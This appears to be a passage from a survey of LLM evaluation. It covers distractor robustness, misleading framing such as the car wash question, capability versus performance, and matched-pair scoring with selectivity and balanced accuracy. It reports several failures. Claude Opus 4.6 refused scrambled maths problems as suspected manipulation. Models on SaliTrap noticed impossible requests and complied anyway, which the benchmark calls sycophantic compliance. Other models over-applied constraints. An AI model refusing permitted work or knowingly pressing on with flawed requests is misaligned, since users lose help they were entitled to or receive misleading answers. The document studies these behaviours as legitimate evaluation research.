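The individual tests are more informative. The table compares scores with no added text to scores with the lookalike passages. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high school students, and MuSiQue is a set of questions that models answer from documents.

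| Model | AIME 2025, clean | AIME 2025, lookalike | MuSiQue, clean | MuSiQue, lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 76.0 | 41.4 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 56.0 | 45.2 | 75.0 | 22.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost under 5 points in mathematics and 50 on the document questions, while R1 lost 35 in mathematics and 13 on the document questions, so calling either model the more distractible one would be misleading. A model can check a suggestion in mathematics by calculation, but in a document test a plausible passage looks much like the evidence the model is supposed to use.

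*AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that robustness also depended on the test for ten newer models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Models with identical scores on the original tasks could have very different drops in score when something in the task changed. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on one benchmark but average on another.

Extra context can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes Llama 3.1 8B completing the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt first included a sentence saying that Russian is the main language in Russia, "Spanish" was among the model's top choices. The added sentence didn't contain the answer, but it made clear that the answer should be a language. Random or unrelated text slightly lowered the correct word's score.

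### Scrambled mathematics problems

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* changes how a problem looks much more drastically. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible changes to AIME problems, such as spelling each word backwards, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, or alternating its words with those of another problem. The prompt gave the rule for any change that needed decoding.

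| Model | Average drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53 |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost most of its points by refusing to process the scrambled prompts, while the two open-weight models beside it in the table tried to solve the problems and failed. The researchers suggest that Claude's safety filters may have misclassified the prompts as attempts to manipulate it. Because its refusals were scored as wrong answers, Claude's score is little evidence of its mathematical capability and shouldn't be grouped with the other two.

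Most of these changes aren't misleading framing, since backward spelling, for example, doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. They also add work, because the model has to decode the text before it can start solving the problem. Golikov and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of tokens before they could answer. The size of the difference still suggests that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro depend much less on the usual layout of a problem. But Gemini's score on the 2024 problems fell from 99% when the text snaked across a grid in rows to 65% when it snaked in columns.

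A different kind of change can lower a model's score even if the problem stays readable. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes an olympiad-style problem that experts edited without changing its answer, using their knowledge of the problem's conventions and unstated assumptions. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 70% to 20%. The organisers chose this single problem as an example, so it shows how much a skilled edit can lower the score but doesn't measure how the model usually performs.

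Golikov and colleagues also tested whether a model's own working can distract it. They asked for solutions to several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one response and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. Models select which earlier text to use through a mechanism called attention, and in some of these models the middle and late layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of it to the finished problems. This fits the idea that working from earlier problems interferes with later ones, but the attention figures don't prove that it caused the errors.

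### When reasoning corrects a first impression

A reasoning model bases each step on what it has already written, so an early decision affects everything after it. Once o1-mini wrote that the small kiwis should come off Sunday's total, correct arithmetic led to 185 instead of the 190 it would have reached by counting them.

Separate attempts avoid this problem because a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others. When Shi and colleagues took the most common of 20 answers to each question, accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 72.4% to 88.1%. One response 20 times as long might not have helped as much, since it could have kept building on an early error.

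Reasoning helps most when the model's first answer comes from habit and the prompt contains the information needed to correct it. In Horrocks's test, for example, GPT-5.5 passed the car wash question only with extended reasoning. Models are also harder to mislead when they can check a calculation or have worked examples, like the students' grades.

Longer reasoning is riskier when the model has already solved the question. Once it has answered a simple question about an apple and an orange, it has only the distractors left to think about. A familiar puzzle adds to the risk because it can lead the model to look for a harder problem.

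Models also have trouble using reasoning to reject a wrong hint that they can't check. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added misleading statements to medical questions, some phrased as authoritative claims or rules. The table shows how often the more focused kind of misleading context misled models at two reasoning settings.

| Model | Change in reasoning setting | Misled at lower setting (%) | Misled at higher setting (%) |
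|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None to medium | 39.6 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Raised to medium | 37.5 | 54.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly with more reasoning, from 42.6% to 39.9%. The same increase in reasoning made Flash-Lite easier to mislead, even though it raised the model's accuracy on the unaltered medical questions from 71.0% to 77.6%. A developer who checked only the unaltered questions would have seen the gain in accuracy and missed that the model had become easier to mislead.

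The difference between models suggests that training affects what they do with extra reasoning. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant text made models worse at both choosing steps and doing arithmetic, and that training on problems with strong distractors improved results even on unfamiliar kinds of problem. When Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers, its average score with lookalike passages rose from 24.6 to 31.5. The average reached 33.4 when they also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information in its reasoning.

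## What clearer wording recovers

When a model gets a question wrong and then answers a reworded version correctly, it is natural to conclude that it could solve the problem all along. Defenders of GPT-3 argued this way about nonsense questions, and researchers now argue this way about the car wash. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model failed under wording A.
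2. It succeeded under wording B.
3. Wording B poses the same problem and does not give the answer away.
4. Therefore, the model did not fail under wording A for lack of the capability.

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions. Elicitation is an evaluator's choice of prompt, settings and tools to try to get the model to show a capability.

One run of each wording can't establish the first two premises, though they look like plain observations. A model that succeeds 70% of the time, as GPT-5 does on the car wash question, will fail one run and pass the next 21% of the time even when the wording stays the same.

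A model can also succeed every time for a reason unrelated to the capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a user who tells a model to reply 57 to any question and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model hasn't done any addition. They propose checking that the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the phrasing changes. On the car wash question, a model that has understood the problem should switch to recommending walking if the user only wants to buy a gift card, and should still say "drive" if the distance is 60 metres instead of 50.

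The third premise is the hardest to satisfy, because rewordings differ in how much help they give.

### A ladder of help

The steps below start with a neutral rewrite of the car wash question and end by stating the missing fact. Each step gives more help than the one before, so correct answers at later steps are weaker evidence.

| Help | Example | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewrite | Leave out the distance | The model can supply the condition when the cue is gone |
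| Instruction to plan | "First say what needs to be accomplished" | It can find the condition when it has to state the goal |
| Hint | "The obvious plan may not work" | It can find the condition when it knows to look for one |
| Leading question | "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" | It can see the conflict when someone points to it |
| Missing fact | "The car has to be at the car wash" | It can draw the conclusion from a stated condition |

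Whether a step gives the answer away depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether a model notices unstated conditions, the hint gives away part of the answer and stating the missing fact gives away all of it. Even stating the missing fact is fair if the test is meant to measure whether a model can reason from a condition it has. The neutral rewrite has a different weakness, because when nobody mentions a short distance, a model might say "drive" out of habit without having thought about where the car is.

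### The car wash question in short and long prompts

Jo tried several of these steps on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 attempts per prompt. The model never recommended driving when it received the question alone, or when the prompt also gave it the role of an expert adviser. When Jo then added an instruction to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result in turn, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 attempts.

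The structured prompt has the model state what needs to be accomplished, without mentioning cars or hidden conditions. The model's answer seems to have determined the rest of its response. It described the task as being about the car in all 17 correct responses and about the person in the three wrong ones. This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could work out the hidden condition for itself, although it comes from a single question.

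Supplying facts helped less. When the prompt gave the adviser role and said that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, but left out the four steps, the model was right 6 times out of 20. Those facts establish where the car is but not where it has to be, so they stop short of the last step on the ladder, although Jo argues that the model had everything it needed. With both the facts and the four steps, the model was right 19 times, and with further background about the trip it was right all 20 times. Jo attributes these increases to the separate layers of the prompt, but differences of one or two answers could easily be chance.

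After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. When the model had received only the original question, it corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up is leading, and it comes close to stating the conflict.

The gain from the structured prompt did not hold when its steps were part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same structured prompt to a newer version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 attempts. Jo then tested the prompt of a working interview-coaching program, which contains the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. With that prompt, Sonnet 4.6 was right in 0 of 20 attempts for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

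According to Jo, the long prompt's instruction "Lead with specifics" makes the model answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, a response began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive. But few responses in the main test followed this pattern. Most never mentioned, even late in the response, that the car had to be at the car wash. With the first profile, none of the 20 mentioned it, and with the second only seven did.

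The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. Jo didn't remove the two instructions one at a time, so the results can't show which one lowered the score. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 with the bare question, so the improvement from 85% to 100% between versions may mean that the newer model follows the four steps better or that it no longer needs them.

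### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Wu and colleagues applied the argument from reframing on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as written. Each also includes figures that prompt calculation, about six on average. In one, the user must move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take.

The impossible element, called the trap, takes one of four forms. A tool may lack a property that the job requires, like the funnel (195 items), or the surroundings may stop it from working, like a compass in a strong magnetic field (164). The request may contradict how time or biology works, such as studying next week to improve last week's exam result (301). Or it may rely on a substitute that the rules don't allow, such as paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens (485).

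A language model acting as judge put each response into one of five categories:

- Strict pass: the model spots the problem at once and declines, with a sound explanation.
- Sycophantic compliance: the model spots the problem early but does the planning or calculation anyway.
- Hijacked reasoning: the model gets absorbed in the figures and raises the problem only later.
- Hard fail: the model never raises the problem.
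- Refusal: the model declines without showing that it understands why.

The table gives the results for all 12 models. "Avoided" is the share of strict passes.

| Model | Avoided (%) | Noticed early but complied (%) | Hard fail, as published (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 13.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 | 37.1 |
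| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1 | 27.8 | 59.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 59.0 |

For every model except MiniMax M2.7, the three columns add up to almost 100%. That leaves no room for hijacked reasoning, although other figures in the paper imply that it was fairly common, at about 12% of responses for Claude Opus 4.7. The hard-fail column therefore probably includes it and overstates how often models failed to raise the problem at all.

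Wu and colleagues kept requests that at least one strong model had failed, and reworded those where a model had detected the trap too easily, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary requests. They also describe missing properties as the hardest kind of trap, but this varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided only 30.3% of those traps, compared with 63.1% of the ones about rules, while missing properties were GPT-5.5's best category, at 52.8%.

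Some of the compliance may be reasonable. In the supermarket request, the user is buying goods for 280 yuan with a 30-yuan discount. A helpful reply would say that the shop won't accept the tokens and that the user will owe 250 yuan in ordinary money. The marking instructions could count that reply as sycophantic compliance, because the model notices the problem and then works out a price.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap. That percentage leaves out the cases in which the model recognised the trap and declined. With those cases included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 62% of the responses in which it recognised the trap early.

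### Asking the same models again

Wu and colleagues took the cases where four models had sycophantically complied and asked again in three ways to find out whether the models had the knowledge they needed. In the first prompt, they hinted that the task might be impossible and told the model to say so instead of continuing. In the second, they revealed that the request was a trap and asked the model to explain what was impossible. In the third, they dropped the request and asked whether a plain statement of the underlying fact was true.

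The first column of figures below, calculated from the previous table, is the share of requests that were re-questioned, out of all those where the model hadn't avoided the trap. The other columns show how often the new prompt turned the response into a strict pass.

| Model | Share of failures re-questioned (%) | Hint (%) | Explicit reveal (%) | Question without context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
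| GLM-5.1 | 60 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 56 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 60.1 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 91.3 |

The explicit reveal and the question without context both recovered over 90% of cases for every model, but they give a lot of help. The reveal states that the premise can't hold and forbids the model to do the task. The question without context supplies the fact that the model was supposed to think of, for example that sand runs out of an open funnel. The correct reply is also always to agree, so a model that agreed with every statement would get every verdict right, though it would still have to give a sensible reason. Mixing in false statements would have controlled for this.

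The hint is a better test because it keeps the original request and doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. It worked nearly as well as the other prompts for three models but recovered only 60.1% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6.

The re-questioning reveals little about hidden knowledge, because the models had already pointed out the problem in the responses that Wu and colleagues selected. It mainly changed whether the model stopped after pointing out the problem, which the first two prompts instructed it to do. The results support the claim that these models often recognise an impossible task and attempt it anyway. They don't cover responses in which a model never mentioned the problem, where missing knowledge is a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the method recovers "the vast majority of these failures".

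A further experiment covered the whole benchmark. Wu and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with three different instructions, each placed before every request. The most effective instruction told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic physical requirements, and to stop if they didn't. It raised avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

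Hard fails fell from 27.1% to 0.4% and from 43.0% to 5.0%. This drop is better evidence that the models could often find a problem they had originally missed. However, objecting was often not enough for a correct response. DeepSeek V4 Pro objected or declined in 95% of its responses but properly avoided the trap in fewer than half. Instructing the models to give a one-sentence verdict first reduced hard fails further but raised avoidance less, to 43.8% and 32.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes produced the verdict as a formality and then ignored it.

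Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so these instructions may have made the models more likely to object to any request. Checking this requires paired scoring, with possible requests alongside the impossible ones.

### What Lisa knew about the curtains

An earlier study included the kind of control that SaliTrap lacks. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people on tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what others know and feel. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Models and people had to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer was no.

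GPT-4 did much worse than people on these faux pas stories, although it matched or beat them on the other tests. It recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but then typically replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. It might have been unable to infer that Lisa didn't know, or unable to choose between that and other possibilities. It might also have made the inference but held back from stating it as fact.

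To separate these explanations, Strachan and colleagues asked the models whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered correctly every time. The older GPT-3.5 also improved but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

The reworded question offered only two options, and "didn't know" was always correct, so a model that always gave that answer would also have scored perfectly. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, suggested knowledge, or gave no indication of either. GPT-4's answers changed accordingly, and 42 of its 90 responses to the neutral version were unsure.

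Meta's LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original faux pas test, but under the same control it didn't distinguish between the neutral stories and the ones that implied knowledge. Its high score probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance. Without the extra versions of the stories, LLaMA2-70B would have looked better than GPT-4 at the inference the test was supposed to measure.

The evidence that GPT-4 had made the inference is therefore strong, but it is less clear that the original answer was a failure. The story doesn't specify what Lisa knew, and Strachan and colleagues count the cautious answer as wrong because people usually commit to a definite answer. The first question tested willingness to draw a conclusion as well as the ability to reach it.

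### Test demands and smaller models

A test can hide a capability without steering the model towards a particular wrong answer. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that aren't part of the ability it is meant to measure, such as a young child not understanding the question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands lower weaker models' scores more than those of stronger models.

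They tested 13 open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and measured each ability with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. For grammar, the more demanding method was to show the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and ask which was more grammatical. The less demanding method was to check which sentence the model gave a higher probability. They used a similar pair of methods for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose between fixed options.

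The less demanding method generally gave better results, but its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number patterns. The same pattern appeared during the training of a single model, OLMo 7B, where the less demanding methods revealed abilities earlier.

The relationship was not significant for the fourth task, which is the closest to misleading framing. In one of its problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, so size didn't help them resist this kind of misdirection.

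Choosing between two answers is also easier than producing one, so hidden ability doesn't account for all of the difference. Hu and Frank reply that a less demanding test isn't necessarily more lenient, since it may measure the intended ability more purely. That is convincing for grammar, where identifying the normal sentence doesn't require explaining the choice, but less so for reasoning, where finding the answer without seeing any options is arguably part of the ability. All the models were also fairly small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions, which would probably have helped them with the demanding versions.

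If a smaller model has more trouble with a test's format than a larger one, the difference in their scores will exaggerate the difference in their knowledge.

### What it means to have a capability

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a machine's odd failures reflect a real difference in ability and when they are superficial. According to the summary in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Firestone proposes that researchers place human limits on machines, place machine limits on people, and adapt tasks to whichever is taking them.

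Millière and Rathkopf take a similar view in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and list three kinds of factor that can hide it. One is task demands, as in the grammar test. Another is too little computation. They describe a model that had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing, the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks". The third is interference, in which one process inside a model disrupts another that could have solved the problem.

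Interference is the factor that best fits misleading framing. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic can learn a general method and still do badly on new problems, because memorised answers interfere with it until later in training. A language model that recites the solution to a famous puzzle could be failing for a similar reason, though confirming this would take evidence from inside the model.

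Researchers can disagree about whether a difficulty is separate from the ability being tested. Language models do well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but worse when the alphabet is scrambled. One group of researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but that this may hold them back less.

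Harding and Sharadin define ability more formally: a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, including the prompt and sampling settings, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. Requiring an attempt excludes prompts that give the model the answer, as in the example of 57. They conclude that a fair comparison may need a different prompt for each model, because the same prompt can lower one model's performance more than another's.

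This definition is lenient toward a model that misleading wording has fooled. An evaluator could treat "walk" as a good answer to a different question, about the best way to cover 50 metres, and exclude it instead of counting it as a failure. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by warning that the evidence becomes less reliable as evaluators exclude more answers. But their definition still requires success under only one set of conditions, however many ordinary prompts the model fails.

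Critics can reply that reliability under ordinary wording is part of competence. Marcus and Davis made a version of this point about GPT-3. Similarly, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) treats a capability as a matter of degree, which developers measure by the model's failure rate. Sonnet 4.6's perfect score with a shorter prompt doesn't help someone using the interview-coaching program.

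Harding and Sharadin can accommodate much of this objection because they distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. To assess ability in a deployment, an evaluator holds fixed whatever the user can't change. Under this distinction, Sonnet 4.6 has the general ability to answer the car wash question but can't do so reliably inside the coaching program.

Whichever standard researchers choose, they should apply it to people too, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests. In the poll of 10,000 people, 28.5% chose to walk to the car wash, and hardly anyone would conclude that these people don't know how a car wash works. An evaluator who excuses their answers as hasty should consider the same excuse for a model that had to answer immediately, unless there is a reason to treat the model differently.

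Much of the disagreement goes away once an evaluator specifies which capability is being tested. A model can show that it knows a car has to be present to be washed when the wording points to the car. Noticing this without help, when a short distance suggests walking, is a separate capability. In a test of this second capability, the misleading detail is part of the problem, so removing it makes the problem easier and the third premise of the argument fails. Success on the clearer version then shows that the model has some of what it needs, but only better answers to the original kind of question can show that it notices unaided that the car must be there.

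## Scoring tricky questions with matched controls

A right answer to a tricky question can be as ambiguous as a wrong one. A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or it may recommend driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. In the second case, it would pass every question of this kind without using the hidden constraint.

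A matched pair, meaning two nearly identical questions with different right answers, can distinguish these two models. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues pair the car wash question with one about going there to buy a gift card. A model that always prefers driving will incorrectly answer "drive" to the gift card question. RPCBench applies the same idea to false premises by pairing clean and corrupted requests. Below, we call the version with the constraint the trap and the version without it the control.

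### Two error rates and one score

Every pair offers a constraint-based action, such as driving, and a tempting one, such as walking. The constraint-based action is right in the trap and the tempting one is right in the control. An evaluator asks each version several times and calculates two rates:

- p_A is how often the model chooses the constraint-based action in the trap, where the constraint is active.
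- p_R is how often it chooses the same action in the control, where the constraint has been removed.

Selectivity is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on traps and on controls:

S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = ½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that always answers "walk" or answers at random gets the same scores. Only a model that answers every trap and control correctly has a selectivity of 1.

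A model can go wrong by missing a constraint that applies, at a rate of 1 − p_A, or by acting on one that doesn't, at a rate of p_R. The latter error is over-activation. Subtracting balanced accuracy from accuracy on the traps gives

p_A − ½ (1 + p_A − p_R) = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Scoring only the traps overstates a model's balanced accuracy when its over-activation rate is higher than its rate of missed constraints. The overstatement is half the difference between the two rates. For example, a model that misses the constraint in 5% of traps and over-applies it in 25% of controls scores 95% on the traps, but its balanced accuracy is 85%. If the two error rates were swapped, it would score 75% on the traps, and its balanced accuracy would still be 85%. Selectivity is 0.70 in both cases and so can't distinguish them, which is why an evaluator should report both error rates with it.

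### One hundred validated pairs

The rewrites in HOB, Li and colleagues' broader benchmark, changed too much to serve as controls. For CORE-100, they rebuilt the scenarios so that the two versions of each scenario differ in a single fact. One pair differs only in that "couch" is replaced with "lamp", because a person can carry a lamp. The versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and never by more than two words.

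Claude drafted the texts, but human ratings determined the answer key. Five trained raters judged each version of each candidate, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. They chose the better action or answered that both would do, that neither would, or that it depends. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. A pair qualified if at least four of the five raters agreed on each version, both checkers approved it, and the raters found the text natural enough and were confident in their answers. Li and colleagues had planned to require an average naturalness of 4 out of 5, but lowered this to 3 because even the unedited traps averaged 3.96.

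Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Some of the rejected ones relied on false constraints. One depended on household bleach being unsuitable for chlorinating a pool, although it works, and another on a jewellery shop not replacing watch batteries, although many do. The exclusion log lists the identifier of HOB's car wash scenario among 15 that still failed after a rewrite, so the question that started this research seems not to be in the benchmark.

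The raters chose the constraint-based action in 96.5% of their judgements on traps and 9.8% on controls, which gives a selectivity of 0.867. This figure overstates how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs these same raters had agreed on.

### How controls change the ranking

Li and colleagues tested ten models on the 100 pairs in July 2026, asking each version seven times. The models chose between two labelled options so that a program could read their choices. The table orders the models by balanced accuracy, and their ranks on traps can be worked out from the p_A column.

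| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank on traps | Rank on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 4 | 5 |
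| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-based action every time in the traps, which puts it first on traps alone. It also chose that action in 18.4% of its answers to the controls:

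S = 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816

balanced accuracy = (1 + 0.816) / 2 = 0.908

This puts Claude Opus 4.6 fourth. Its score on the traps exceeds its balanced accuracy by 9.2 points. That gap is exactly half its over-activation rate because it missed no constraints, and misses would have narrowed the gap. Its errors were also consistent. Based on its most frequent choice in each version, it handled 81 pairs correctly and acted on the constraint in both versions of the other 19. GPT-OSS-120B also over-applied the constraint in 19 pairs, but it missed the constraint in another 14.

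All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. Scoring the models on traps alone therefore overstated their performance, by amounts ranging from 4.3 points for DeepSeek R1 to 11.1 points for GPT-5.4. All ten differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The order of the leading models is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for selectivity runs from 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the intervals of all five leading models overlap. The models answered the same pairs, so comparing two models pair by pair would be more precise, but Li and colleagues don't report such comparisons.

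Balanced accuracy also assumes that traps and controls matter equally. If hidden constraints apply in a share q of real situations, a model's expected accuracy is

q × p_A + (1 − q) × (1 − p_R)

With the figures in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would overtake DeepSeek R1 if constraints applied in more than about 64% of situations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro if they applied in more than about 90%. Scoring only the traps amounts to setting q to 100%. The errors can also differ in seriousness. Someone who drives to collect a lamp wastes a little petrol, while someone who sets out on foot to collect a couch comes home without it. An evaluator could therefore reasonably give missed constraints more weight, but would still need the controls to measure how much over-activation accompanied a model's success on the traps.

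Two more versions of each trap tested whether models could use a constraint once the prompt stated it. One added a clause stating the missing condition, such as the couch being too heavy to carry, and the other added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's fabric. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Compared with that version, stating the condition raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. These models could evidently use many of the conditions they had failed to infer.

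### Prompt fixes under paired scoring

A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything raises both p_A and p_R, which looks like better reasoning if only traps are scored. Jo's four-step prompt for the car wash question and the instructions that Wu and colleagues tried on SaliTrap both raised scores on traps, but neither experiment included controls.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 pairs. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. Testing each prompt on four models gave twelve comparisons, which the researchers had specified in advance. Only one showed an improvement in selectivity that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The prompt to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, a small gain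 for a model that was already among the best. Six of the twelve estimates were negative.

For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions raised p_A by 0.4 points and p_R by 4.9, so its selectivity fell by about 0.04. A fourth prompt, which was not one of the planned comparisons, did far more damage. It instructed the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's over-activation rate rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on the traps hardly changed, so a test without controls would not have detected the harm.

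These results are weaker evidence about models that often miss constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 100% on the traps and two of the other three models scored above 90%, so there were few missed constraints for the prompts to fix. Llama 4 Scout had the most room to improve, but Li and colleagues didn't include it in this experiment.

With the prompt about necessary conditions, Llama 4 Scout's overall accuracy on HOB rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, where a question counted as correct only if all ten answers were right. But accuracy on the traps fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The whole gain came from questions without the constraint, where accuracy rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. Including controls is therefore not enough if the evaluator reports only an overall average.

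### Judges that know the constraint

Researchers who use a language model as a judge may tell it what a question is meant to test, and may give it the same notes for both versions of a matched pair. Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing notes by having GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 responses in which a program had already identified the choice.

When the judge was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the program on all 480 responses. When it was also given the trap's constraint, it still agreed on all 360 responses to versions in which the constraint applied. But it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the controls wrong, because it applied a constraint that the edit had removed. A model with perfect selectivity would therefore have appeared to over-apply nearly every constraint.

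This experiment shows the danger of shared notes, but it doesn't show that HOB's marks were equally bad. For each control, HOB's judge received a note saying that the constraint had been removed. Two people who checked the judge's marks still agreed with it less often on the controls (75% and 87%) than on the other versions (89% to 97%).

A scoring problem may also explain a conflict between two studies by overlapping groups of researchers. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge every answer and reported that prompt fixes greatly reduced accuracy on controls. The table shows how many points of control accuracy each model lost when the prompt told it to list the necessary conditions. Negative numbers are gains.

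| Model | Loss when a model judged the answers | Loss when a program read the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | −1 |

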